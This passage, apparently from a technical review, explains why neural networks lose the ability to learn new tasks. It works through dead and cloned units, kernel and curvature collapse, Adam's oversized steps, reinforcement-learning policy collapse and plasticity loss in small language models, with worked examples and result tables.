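Many units die within a few steps of a change of task. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* observed this by training a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then reshuffling the labels and continuing training with the same weights and Adam averages.

At the moment of the switch, the network is confident and mostly wrong. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to an image's old label, which is now incorrect, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The usual classification loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the loss on this image is about 9.1. Giving every label 10% would reduce it to 2.3, and this requires no knowledge of the new labels. The quickest way to reduce the loss is therefore to become less confident, and during the first hundred or so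 updates the network's predictions spread out over the ten digits. The paper calls this the "erasing" phase.

A network can become less confident by shrinking either its final weights or the outputs of the hidden units that feed them. In the experiment, the network mostly shrank the hidden units' outputs. Shrinking a ReLU unit's output means lowering its weighted sum on the inputs where that sum is positive, but for many units the gradient lowered the sum on every input. Adam's outdated averages made these steps far too large, so some units went from active to dead within a few updates. Other units moved the opposite way until they were active on every input and so behaved linearly. Convolutional networks with other activation functions showed similar spikes in the number of linearised units.

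In the next phase, "disentanglement", the network learns the new labels. Different images now change the weights in different directions, and some of the dead units become active again. The recovery is only partial, so damage can accumulate over a long series of switches.

Clearing Adam's running averages at the switch roughly halved the number of dead units. The outdated averages therefore explain much of the spike, but having to unlearn old answers damages the network even without them.

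### Why no single measure explains every case

No single one of these changes appears to be the whole explanation, because none reliably tracked plasticity loss in a 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues. They trained 128 agents to classify images for rewards and repeatedly tested how well the agents could fit new targets. They then compared plasticity with the size of the weights, the rank of the weights, the rank of the hidden layer's outputs and the number of inactive units. All the correlations were weak, and each was positive in some settings and negative in others. For example, larger weights went with greater plasticity loss when the images came from CIFAR-10, but with slightly less when they came from MNIST.

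Lewandowski and colleagues found counterexamples in an even simpler problem, in which networks learned 1,280 MNIST images whose labels changed periodically, with results averaged over 30 runs. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative sums and so cannot produce dead units, still lost plasticity. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, the rank fell but the network kept learning. A deep network with no activation function also kept learning, although its weights grew. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports that a standard network's weights grew on five benchmarks, but it lost plasticity on only three.

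These results show that none of the measures is a reliable gauge of plasticity, but the underlying changes could still cause its loss. Lyle and colleagues assumed that a cause would correlate with the damage in the same direction everywhere. However, a cause can trigger damage that then stops the cause from growing.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* explains how the size of a network's weights can contribute to plasticity loss without rising in step with it. For example, two networks might both start with a weight norm of 1. In one, the norm climbs to 10 and learning becomes slow. In the other, the norm climbs to 4, where most of the units saturate and no longer pass gradients back, so the weights stop growing and the network can hardly learn at all. Weight growth has harmed both networks, but the one with smaller weights has lost more plasticity.

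L2 regularisation can even reverse the relationship between dormant units and weight size, because it keeps shrinking a dead unit's weights while no gradient counteracts it. When Robine and colleagues compared eight training methods on CIFAR-100, those that left the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights (a rank correlation of −0.95). Effective rank was also inconsistent. In Continual ImageNet it was 92 under standard training and between 257 and 333 for methods that combined batch normalisation with L2 regularisation, but on CIFAR-100 it did not distinguish between the methods.

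Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed are better evidence than correlations. In such experiments, restoring the norm of the weights, clearing Adam's averages and adding a constant to the targets each had a clear effect. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* concludes that no single property explains every case, but that a handful of independent mechanisms account for a large share of them. *SingularClip* (2026) treats dormant units, outdated optimiser averages and a falling effective learning rate as separate problems, each with its own remedy.

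Networks that lose plasticity probably change in ways beyond dead units, weight size and effective rank. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse but left all three much as they were. In language models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that dormant units could not fully explain the loss of plasticity.

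Blocking one of these mechanisms does not block the others. Leaky ReLU prevents dead units, for instance, but its units can still become linearised. One mechanism can also set off another, as when Adam's outdated averages produce oversized steps that kill units.

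## Why does further training not repair the damage?

A network that has lost plasticity has as many weights as a fresh one, and some setting of those weights would do the new task just as well, but gradient descent fails to reach it. One explanation is that the weights have entered a region that gradient steps cannot leave. Others are that the outputs can now change in only a few ways, or that the loss no longer has curvature in most directions.

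### Frozen and cloned units

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, treat a network's weights as a point moving through a space with one dimension per weight. They define a trap as a smaller region of this space where the gradient always points along the region rather than out of it. If the region is flat, like a line or a plane, training steps of any size also stay inside it. They focus mainly on traps that exist for any loss function, because changing the task doesn't let the weights escape from these.

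Frozen units, such as dead ReLU units, create one such trap because their incoming weights get no gradient, whatever the loss is. The proof applies only to units that stay frozen on all the inputs they receive, so it does not cover dead units that recover when earlier layers change.

The other kind of trap consists of cloned units. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units without biases and two outputs, which has to copy its input: (1, 0) should give (1, 0), and (0, 1) should give (0, 1). This requires two different units. Suppose all eight weights start at 0.4, so that the units are clones. Each unit outputs 0.4 for either input, and each output of the network is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. The error is −0.68 where the target is 1 and 0.32 where it is 0. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, every weight has the same gradient:

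0.4 × (−0.68 + 0.32) = −0.144

With a step size of 0.1, all eight weights rise to 0.4144, and the units are still clones. The weights keep rising together until every weight and every output is 0.5. The errors are then −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel in every gradient, so learning stops.

A small random change can break the tie. Suppose it moves the first unit's incoming weights to 0.51 and 0.49, and the second unit's to 0.49 and 0.51. The outputs are still 0.5, but the units' weights into the first output now have different gradients:

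first unit: −0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.49 = −0.01

second unit: −0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.01

One step moves these weights to 0.501 and 0.499. At the next step, that difference pushes the incoming weights further apart, and the first unit's become 0.5101 and 0.4899. The gap soon grows by about 10% per step, and after roughly 60 steps every output is within 0.05 of its target.

Joudaki and colleagues prove that clones persist under stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, and under Adam if its running averages start when the cloning does. The proof also covers units with different weights if certain sums of weights match. To test it, they trained small networks, widened them by copying units and continued training, and the copies remained clones. In fully connected networks, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for one step was enough to make the copies start to separate. Copies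 in Vision Transformers, a newer design for images, also separated after a small disturbance, but not by much.

Ordinary learning may lead networks towards these traps. Late in training on a fixed task, the last hidden layer often gives nearly the same outputs for all images of a class, which makes many units redundant. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) likewise argues that simple solutions tend to leave spare capacity in dead or duplicate units, and that gradient descent cannot use this capacity when the task changes. Pressure towards more diverse features is also risky because, according to Joudaki and colleagues, a more negative bias makes ReLU units' outputs less correlated but brings the units closer to dying.

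### When units are only nearly identical

When ordinary training makes units similar, small differences usually remain between them. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these differences can fail to grow, unlike those in the example above. The paper studies two ReLU units that feed a single output. An earlier task makes the units' weights point in nearly the same direction, and a new task rewards pointing them in opposite directions.

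On inputs where both units are on, their outputs add up to one straight-line function, so the loss gives no reason to separate them. Only inputs that switch on one unit and not the other push them apart. If the angle between the weights is δ, such inputs make up a share δ ÷ π of the data. L2 regularisation shrinks the angle exponentially during the earlier task and goes on shrinking it in the new one until such an input turns up. The expected number of these inputs in all future batches is therefore limited to about

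batch size × δ ÷ (π × L2 strength × step size)

With batches of 16, an L2 strength of 0.05, a step size of 0.001 and an angle of one millionth of a radian, the expected number of examples that could separate the network's units is about 0.1, so the network will probably never receive one.

In a simulation with those settings and long earlier training, four runs of stochastic gradient descent on the new task did no better than a single unit could. Gradient descent on the average loss over all inputs did better, because that average includes the rare inputs. The proof covers only about 1% of random starting weights. If the length of the earlier training is fixed, small enough steps lead to recovery.

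### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Even in a network without exact clones or dead units, changing the weights may alter the outputs in only a few ways. The empirical neural tangent kernel, K, measures this. It is a table with a row and a column for each training example. Each entry is the dot product of two examples' gradients, where each gradient is that of the network's output, not its loss, with respect to all the weights. A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the output on the other.

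*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* uses the kernel to approximate how much one gradient step reduces the loss. If r is the list of errors and the loss is half the sum of their squares, then

fall in loss ≈ step size × rᵀKr

To compute rᵀKr, multiply each entry of K by the errors on its two examples and add up the results.

A network that ignores its input and outputs an adjustable constant has a rank-one kernel, with every entry equal to 1. On four examples with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1, rᵀKr is 16. With errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the loss is the same, but rᵀKr is 0 and the network cannot improve. A network with a rank-one kernel can correct only one pattern of errors. If the errors on 1,000 examples are random, that pattern accounts on average for a thousandth of the sum of their squares.

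Learning is still possible with a nearly rank-one kernel, but it is slow. Suppose each diagonal entry is 1.01 instead of 1. With a step size of 0.25, a uniform error almost vanishes in one step, but the alternating errors shrink by only 0.25% per step and take about 277 steps to halve. Increasing the step size helps little, because above about 0.5 the uniform error grows.

The paper reports kernels computed for batches of 64 examples. After a few hundred steps of training on targets with a large average, a network's kernel was close to the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-one matrix. Networks that had memorised several sets of random labels in turn showed a similar fault, even with leaky ReLU, though less severely. Different kinds of training thus damaged the kernel in similar ways, although the paper compared only a handful of networks.

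### Lost curvature

The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) measured these eigenvalues at the start of new tasks. In Continual ImageNet under standard training, the loss curved in many directions at task 50 but in only a few isolated directions by task 300. This collapse came before the networks failed to learn.

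To work out how many directions a network needs, Prakash and colleagues analysed a simplified one. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, and each unit's on–off response to every input stays as it was at the start. The outputs are then a linear function of the trainable weights, and the kernel K never changes. Under gradient descent with squared error and step size η, the errors after n steps are

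rₙ = (I − ηK)ⁿ r₀

where I is the identity matrix. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. For it to fall to a fraction γ of its original size within n steps, the eigenvalue must satisfy

λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/n)) ÷ η ≈ −ln γ ÷ (ηn)

With a step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.23. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.02, 82% of the error would remain. The number of eigenvalues at or above the threshold is the ε-rank. Training can succeed only if

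γ × (size of the initial error in the slow directions) ≤ tolerated error

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Whether it holds also depends on the task, because a network with a low ε-rank can still learn if the errors lie in its few fast directions. As the ε-rank falls, a new task is less likely to meet the condition.

With squared error, the kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. For classification, the same is true only after weighting the kernel by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

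With squared error, the simplified network's kernel is constant, so the network can show the effects of a collapse but not how one develops. Prakash and colleagues also prove that rearranging pixels does not change the kernel of an infinitely wide version. They therefore attribute the collapse in Permuted MNIST to the effects of earlier training on the network rather than to the new inputs.

### Comparing the explanations

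The three accounts overlap. A dead unit adds nothing to the kernel and clones add the same contribution twice, so both reduce the number of ways in which the outputs can change. The accounts differ on whether longer training would help. An exact trap lasts however long training continues, unless something disturbs it. A small eigenvalue only slows learning, so ten times as many steps would lower the threshold tenfold.

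The rank condition may also explain why networks in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* coped well with gradual change. A slightly altered task starts with small errors, so even the slow part may be tolerable. The theorem about traps does not explain why the speed of change would matter.

Joudaki and colleagues link loss of plasticity to training in which a network's features change a great deal. The constant-kernel calculation assumes that the features change little, so it can describe how a damaged network will handle its next task, but not how damage builds up over many tasks.

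Researchers have tested the ideas in ordinary networks, though less rigorously than in simplified ones. Joudaki and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision Transformers on 40 tasks of five image classes each. As training accuracy fell, the share of dead or duplicate units rose. This correlation does not show that the units caused the decline.

Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian in convolutional and residual networks and in an agent controlling a simulated ant. Several remedies designed for different faults preserved curvature, and when the researchers removed their own remedy, curvature and performance declined together. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the remedy also penalises large weights, which could have had its own effect. They report no results for language models.

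### Predicting plasticity in advance

The number of directions still available to a network can fail to predict how well it will learn, because the remaining error may lie in a direction it has lost. When all the weights in the two-unit network are 0.5, its kernel for the four outputs (two for each input) has eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Three of the four directions are available, but the remaining error lies entirely in the fourth.

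In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent can fail to make any progress, at any step size, even when a network's hidden outputs and kernel have almost full rank. They construct such a network for any number of examples from four upwards. With a wide enough random network, one step of gradient descent would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error.

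They propose a measure called optimisation readiness, which uses the gradient on the new task:

readiness = (‖g‖² ÷ L) × (‖g‖² ÷ (‖g‖² + V))

Here ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient, L is the current loss and V is the variance of the gradient across batches. With squared error, ‖g‖² is proportional to rᵀKr, so readiness is the kernel's prediction relative to the current loss, reduced when the gradient is noisy. If the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough, readiness sets a lower limit on the relative improvement from one step.

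Wang and colleagues saved copies of small networks throughout training and compared them in pairs. The table shows how often each measure identified the copy that would improve more over the next 100 steps, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Slowly-Changing Regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of hidden outputs | 70.4% | 87.3% |
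| Kernel rank | 77.9% | not measured |
| Hessian rank | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Readiness needs labelled examples from the new task, so it cannot be used to predict trouble before that task arrives. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this requirement by showing the network synthetic images of random shapes, drawing labels from the network's own predictions and measuring the average squared gradient. Across 3,000 Continual ImageNet tasks, this measure predicted accuracy on the next ten tasks better than weight size or the share of dormant units did. But after Cheng controlled for the task's position in the sequence, the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Some of the rest is unpredictable because the pairs of classes are chosen at random and differ in difficulty.

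A record of a network's past training might help predict how well it will learn, beyond what can be predicted from its current state. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) tested this by training copies of small networks on a new task for 100 updates. Predictions that used the training history had errors 21% larger than predictions from the current state alone, but the 90% interval ran from 92% larger to 8% smaller. The test used only six training runs, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 or more.

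## Why do reinforcement-learning agents degrade even when their world stays the same?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately changed the task. A reinforcement-learning agent changes the data it learns from as it improves, so its performance can collapse even when its world stays the same. Loss of plasticity is one possible cause, but too little exploration or unstable value estimates can produce a similar fall in reward.

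### How an agent changes its own training data

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. Many agents also have a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

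As the policy improves, the agent visits different states. A robot that has learned to walk rarely lies on its back any more, so it collects less data about getting up and more about moving fast. The critic's targets change too, because agents usually compute them partly from the critic's own estimates:

target = reward + 0.99 × estimated value of next state

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the critic values the next state at 10, so the target is 10.9. If the critic's estimate later rises to 50, the target for the same experience becomes 50.5. Because targets change in this way, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each round of training as a new learning task.

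Agents differ in how long they keep their data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it for several passes and discards it. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC) store experience in a large replay buffer and train on samples from it. A large buffer can hide the effect of new data, so Dohare and colleagues consider loss of plasticity most relevant to agents with a small buffer or none.

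### A simulated ant on an unchanging floor

Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints. The ant earned reward for moving forwards and for each time step it kept going, and lost reward for large actions and hard contacts. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended early if the ant jumped too high.

In one experiment, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, to a value between 0.02 and 2. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Modified versions of PPO also lost reward at each change, but the better ones recovered as the ant adjusted its gait.

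The researchers then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps in 30 runs. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps, the point at which experiments of this kind typically stop, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently. PPO's performance also fell substantially on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, in runs of up to 100 million steps.

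The ant's networks changed in much the same way as the image classifiers that had lost plasticity. Most units became dormant, the remaining ones became less diverse, and the weights kept growing. These changes are consistent with a loss of plasticity but do not establish that it caused the decline. Dohare and colleagues attribute the decline partly to forgetting, since the ant lost a gait it had already learned, and partly to loss of plasticity, since it could not learn a good one again. They also note that an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to gather useful data. For example, an ant that falls over right away gathers little data about walking, even if its networks can still learn.

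A policy collapse is a large and lasting fall from an agent's own earlier performance. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) counted one whenever the reward per episode dropped at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. They trained a faster version of the ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million, and repeated this 15 times. PPO with Adam reached a high peak but ended with an average reward below zero. Its share of dormant units rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around when its reward fell.

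Agents collapse in some tasks but not others. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that PPO collapsed in three of six Atari video games and three of four simulated-robot tasks. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports collapse in only some simulated-robot tasks.

### Adam's oversized steps

The Adam optimiser contributed to the ant's decline. Its default settings had already broken a small network whose labels suddenly changed, and a reinforcement-learning agent can meet a similar jump in its gradients when its behaviour takes it into unfamiliar states. If m is Adam's running average of a weight's gradient g, and v is that of g², the standard rules are:

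new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

step = learning rate × m ÷ √v

Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for so long that both averages are near zero, and then it jumps to a constant value. After t updates, m has reached a fraction 1 − 0.9ᵗ of its final value and v a fraction 1 − 0.999ᵗ. The size of the gradient cancels out, leaving

step ÷ learning rate = (1 − 0.9ᵗ) ÷ √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

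Under a constant gradient, this ratio rises well above 1, because v lags behind m, and eventually settles at 1, the normal step size. If both decay rates are 0.99, the ratio is √(1 − 0.99ᵗ), which never exceeds 1. The table gives the step as a multiple of its normal size.

| Updates since the jump | Decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Both decay rates 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.22 |
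| 12 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With the standard settings, the step peaks at about 6.6 times its normal size on the twelfth update. Real gradients are noisy and rarely start from zero, so this is an idealised case.

Dohare and colleagues measured the largest weight change in any update cycle during each million steps of training. Standard Adam regularly made very large changes. Setting both of its decay rates to 0.99 made them much smaller, and the ant then performed much better. But large weight changes explain only part of the damage, because the ant's performance still declined over successive changes of friction, and its network's weights kept growing even when the friction stayed constant.

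### Too little exploration

Grieco and colleagues propose that the ant's trouble comes largely from its exploration noise. For robots like the ant, PPO usually chooses each action by adding random noise to the output of the policy network:

action = network's output + σ × random number

The random number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so σ sets how widely the agent explores. Training adjusts σ along with the weights and often shrinks it, because noise lowers the reward once the agent has found a good action.

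Shrinking σ also makes training less stable. PPO's updates depend on how the logarithm of an action's probability density changes with the network's output. That slope is the random number divided by σ, and the curvature has size 1 ÷ σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, a typical slope becomes 10 times steeper and the curvature 100 times greater, so a step size that was safe before may now be too large. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves similar relationships for PPO's full loss under certain assumptions, and confirms them on a simulated robot arm by repeatedly resetting σ to its initial value during training.

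They then reran the changing-friction ant 100 times, recording σ. Reward collapsed in the runs where σ collapsed, while the remedies that prevented the collapse of reward also kept σ larger. Two further tests changed σ or the step size directly:

- **Smaller steps.** The researchers made σ shrink as it does in standard PPO but scaled the learning rate by σ². The collapse disappeared, but reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.
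- **More noise.** They recorded how σ changed in runs with L2 regularisation and made standard PPO follow the same schedule. It then did about as well as the regularised agent, without any L2 regularisation of its own.

The second test is strong evidence because changing the noise alone restored performance. The first suggests that the steps were too large for the steeper loss and that the agent explored too little to find a new gait. But σ affects both the data an agent collects and the shape of its loss, so the tests cannot fully separate these two problems. Neither test shows whether the policy network had also lost plasticity, but a probe task could, because it requires no exploration.

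In a related experiment, Grieco and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm, locked its base joint and continued training. Agents whose σ was reset to 1 solved the altered task within 100 rounds of training, well ahead of agents without the reset. The reset didn't change the network's weights, so they could evidently still adapt. The advantage carried over to a real arm, although the researchers tested only one policy per method there.

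Shrinking noise does not explain every collapse. *No Representation, No Trust* describes agents in Atari games whose action probabilities were still widely spread after collapse but were the same in every state. Such an agent acts randomly enough to explore, but its network no longer distinguishes one situation from another. Agents collapsed this way sooner when they trained for more passes over each batch.

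### Primacy bias and the Atari games

In 2022, before the ant experiments, Nikishin and colleagues described agents that learn too much from their earliest experience, a problem they named the primacy bias. An agent's first data come from a poor policy, and training on them too heavily can make it worse at learning from better data later. According to Dohare and colleagues, Nikishin and colleagues found that many agents did better if their networks were occasionally reset while the replay buffer was kept. A fresh network could evidently learn more from the stored experience than the old one could.

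Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games, and the agents lost their ability to learn good policies. Fewer units were active for any given input, which contributed to shrinking gradients. Sokar and colleagues (2023) reported that dormant units built up in agents that played Atari games.

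Weight growth can help an agent learn a single game, even though it slows learning across a series of games. In a network with layer normalisation, larger weights lower the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues found that agents like DQN need this decline to learn some parts of their value estimates, which may explain why L2 regularisation often hurts them. When the game changes, however, the effective learning rate may already be too low. On a sequence of Atari games, an agent with its weight norm held constant outperformed a newly initialised standard agent after 400 million frames of training.

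More recent work suggests that the problem depends on the algorithm. In the changing tasks of *Forager* (2026), a small test environment, PPO lost plasticity while DQN showed no severe loss, even though both used layer normalisation. DQN's replay buffer may have helped, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

### Unstable value estimates

Some failures that look like primacy bias may start in the critic. When an update raises the value estimate for one state, it can also raise the estimate for the next state, because the network uses the same weights for both. For example, if the first estimate rises by 1 and the second by 1.1, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the first state rises by about 1.09, so the estimate is further from its target than before. If the agent has too little data about the next state to correct that state's estimate, repeated updates can push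 both estimates up without limit.

Hussing and colleagues (2024), whose work Bordne and Biedenkapp summarise, attribute the primacy bias to this kind of divergence rather than to overfitting. Early in training, an agent has tried few actions, so it has little data to correct an inflated estimate. The two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards, because targets with a large average can themselves damage a network's ability to learn.

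Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked plasticity and value estimates separately. They trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated-robot tasks with random noise added to the agents' observations or actions, with five runs for each setting. The results differed between tasks:

- **Running on four legs.** With strong observation noise, the standard agent's value estimates diverged and training did not recover. Most agents that ended no better than random had also suffered a severe loss of plasticity.
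- **Walking as a humanoid.** Value estimates did not diverge in a comparable way. Many agents failed under strong noise even though they had lost only a little plasticity.
- **Running on two legs.** Observation noise left agents more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents earned slightly less reward.

An agent can therefore lose plasticity without losing reward, or the reverse. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that loss of plasticity tends to cause a gradual decline, while diverging value estimates cause sudden and severe failure, which noise makes more likely.

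Biased value estimates can also ruin the training of a language model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) links them to a failure in models trained with PPO to solve problems through long written reasoning. The models' answers became much shorter and their test scores fell as soon as training began. Because the failure came so early, it is unlikely to be damage that built up over a long run of reinforcement learning.

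### Churn

An update meant to correct a network's outputs on one batch of data also changes its outputs on other data. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call these uncontrolled changes churn. Churn can spread in an agent because changes to its value estimates alter its policy, which changes the data it collects next.

The empirical neural tangent kernel, K, shows how large these side effects are. After one gradient step on a single training example, with squared error,

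change on another example ≈ step size × K entry for the pair × (target − output on the training example)

When a kernel is nearly rank-one, with 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, an update that raises the training example's output by 1.01 also raises every other output by about 1. The network can then barely change its response to one state without changing its response to all of them.

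Some churn is normal. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found similar amounts in two very different agents, one training on batches of 32 examples and the other on batches of 2,560. Churn was highest early in training but stayed high after performance had levelled off, so high churn alone does not mean that an agent is failing.

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that as agents lost plasticity, churn increased and the rank of the kernel fell. They then added a penalty for changing outputs outside the training batch. Across 24 environments with changing tasks, the penalty improved performance and beat related methods in most cases. This is evidence that churn helps cause plasticity loss, but the penalty also alters the size of the training steps, which could account for some of the benefit.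 The experiments do not test whether churn causes collapse in an unchanging world.

### Good experience that agents fail to use

An agent may perform poorly because its exploration never finds a good way to act, or because it finds one but cannot learn to repeat it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) separates these causes by comparing the best experience an agent has collected with the average performance of its learned policy. Across the environments and algorithms tested, the best experience was two to three times better than the policy's average. Adding rewards for exploration or using larger networks widened the gap.

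In a deterministic world, an agent that starts from the same state and repeats its best sequence of actions will earn the same reward again, so the gap is performance it could have achieved. Where chance affects the outcome, some of the gap is due to luck. Berseth concludes that the main limit on difficult tasks is often how well agents learn from experience, rather than how well they explore. This is consistent with the ant results, because σ affects both how well PPO learns and what it explores.

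An agent may fail to use its best experience because earlier training damaged its network, but unstable value estimates or a badly chosen step size could produce the same gap. Training a fresh network on the same stored experience, with the same settings, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the fresh network learned much more than the old one, the earlier training would be the cause.

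## Do large language models lose the ability to learn during long training?

Small language models become slightly slower at learning a new language if they train for long enough, and larger ones take longer to reach that point. Researchers have measured this directly only in models far smaller than commercial ones. For models with billions of parameters, most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, where much of the harm is that models forget what they learned earlier, rather than lose plasticity.

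A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards, for instance on examples of instructions and good responses. Most large language models are Transformers, networks that combine ordinary layers of units with attention layers, which let the model use earlier tokens to predict the next one.

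### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained Transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights and biases). These counts exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The table's size depends largely on the vocabulary, and in the smallest model it adds 49 million parameters.

Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with a new sample of English. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese as a probe task. Vietnamese was chosen because it belongs to a different language family from the other eight, which limits how much a model can carry over. The score was the area under the copy's loss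 curve on unseen Vietnamese text, so a smaller area means faster learning.

The researchers also cleared the optimiser's running averages whenever the language changed, so outdated averages cannot explain the results.

### When each model began to worsen

Most of the models learned Vietnamese faster after some extra training on the other languages, and became slower only with further training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues defined the onset of plasticity loss as the point where the area was smallest. To locate it, they added probes within cycles and averaged neighbouring scores in groups of three. The last column of the table gives the onset according to a formula they fitted to the results.

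| Parameters | Onset (tasks) | Tokens by then | Fitted onset (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

The changes were small. The 53-million model's area fell at most 0.5% below its value after the first cycle, and the 314-million model's fell just over 1.5%, before both began to grow. The choice of earlier language had about as large an effect. For the 12-million model, the area was 2% larger after training on Japanese alone than after training on English alone.

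The onset is also only the point where learning starts to slow. A model at its onset is learning Vietnamese faster than at any other time in the run, and it may still learn faster than a fresh network long afterwards. *FIRE* (2026) gives an example from another test of continued pretraining, in which longer initial training made a language model worse at learning from later data, but replacing all its weights with new random ones did not produce a better model.

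Repeated text may have worsened the later decline. Each language's training set held 100 billion tokens, so after 20 cycles the models must have been training on some text again. All the onsets came before then.

### Extrapolating to larger models

The fitted formula is a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and T is the number of tasks before the onset. For a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters would begin to worsen 7^0.8269, or about 5, times later, after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

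Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of only 1.77. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models will delay plasticity loss but not prevent it. The diminishing returns are uncertain, however. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so it is only 1.7 standard errors below 1, the value at which the onset would be proportional to size.

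The predictions also go far beyond the data. A model with a billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest one tested, and a model with 7 billion is 22 times the size. The researchers fitted other formulas but preferred the power law because it best predicted the onset for a model left out of the fit. The next table shows what three of their formulas imply for larger models.

| Formula | Error on a left-out model (tasks) | Onset at 1 billion parameters | Onset at 7 billion parameters |
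|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18 | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9.0 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 31 | 1.9 trillion tokens | 12.6 trillion tokens |
| Logarithmic | 25 | 0.6 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |

At 7 billion parameters, the highest prediction is 14 times the lowest. Even if the power law is right, its prediction of 9 trillion tokens is a rough guess, because changing the exponent by one standard error, while holding the curve fixed at the middle of the data, moves the prediction to about 5 trillion or 15 trillion.

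### Training on a steady mixture

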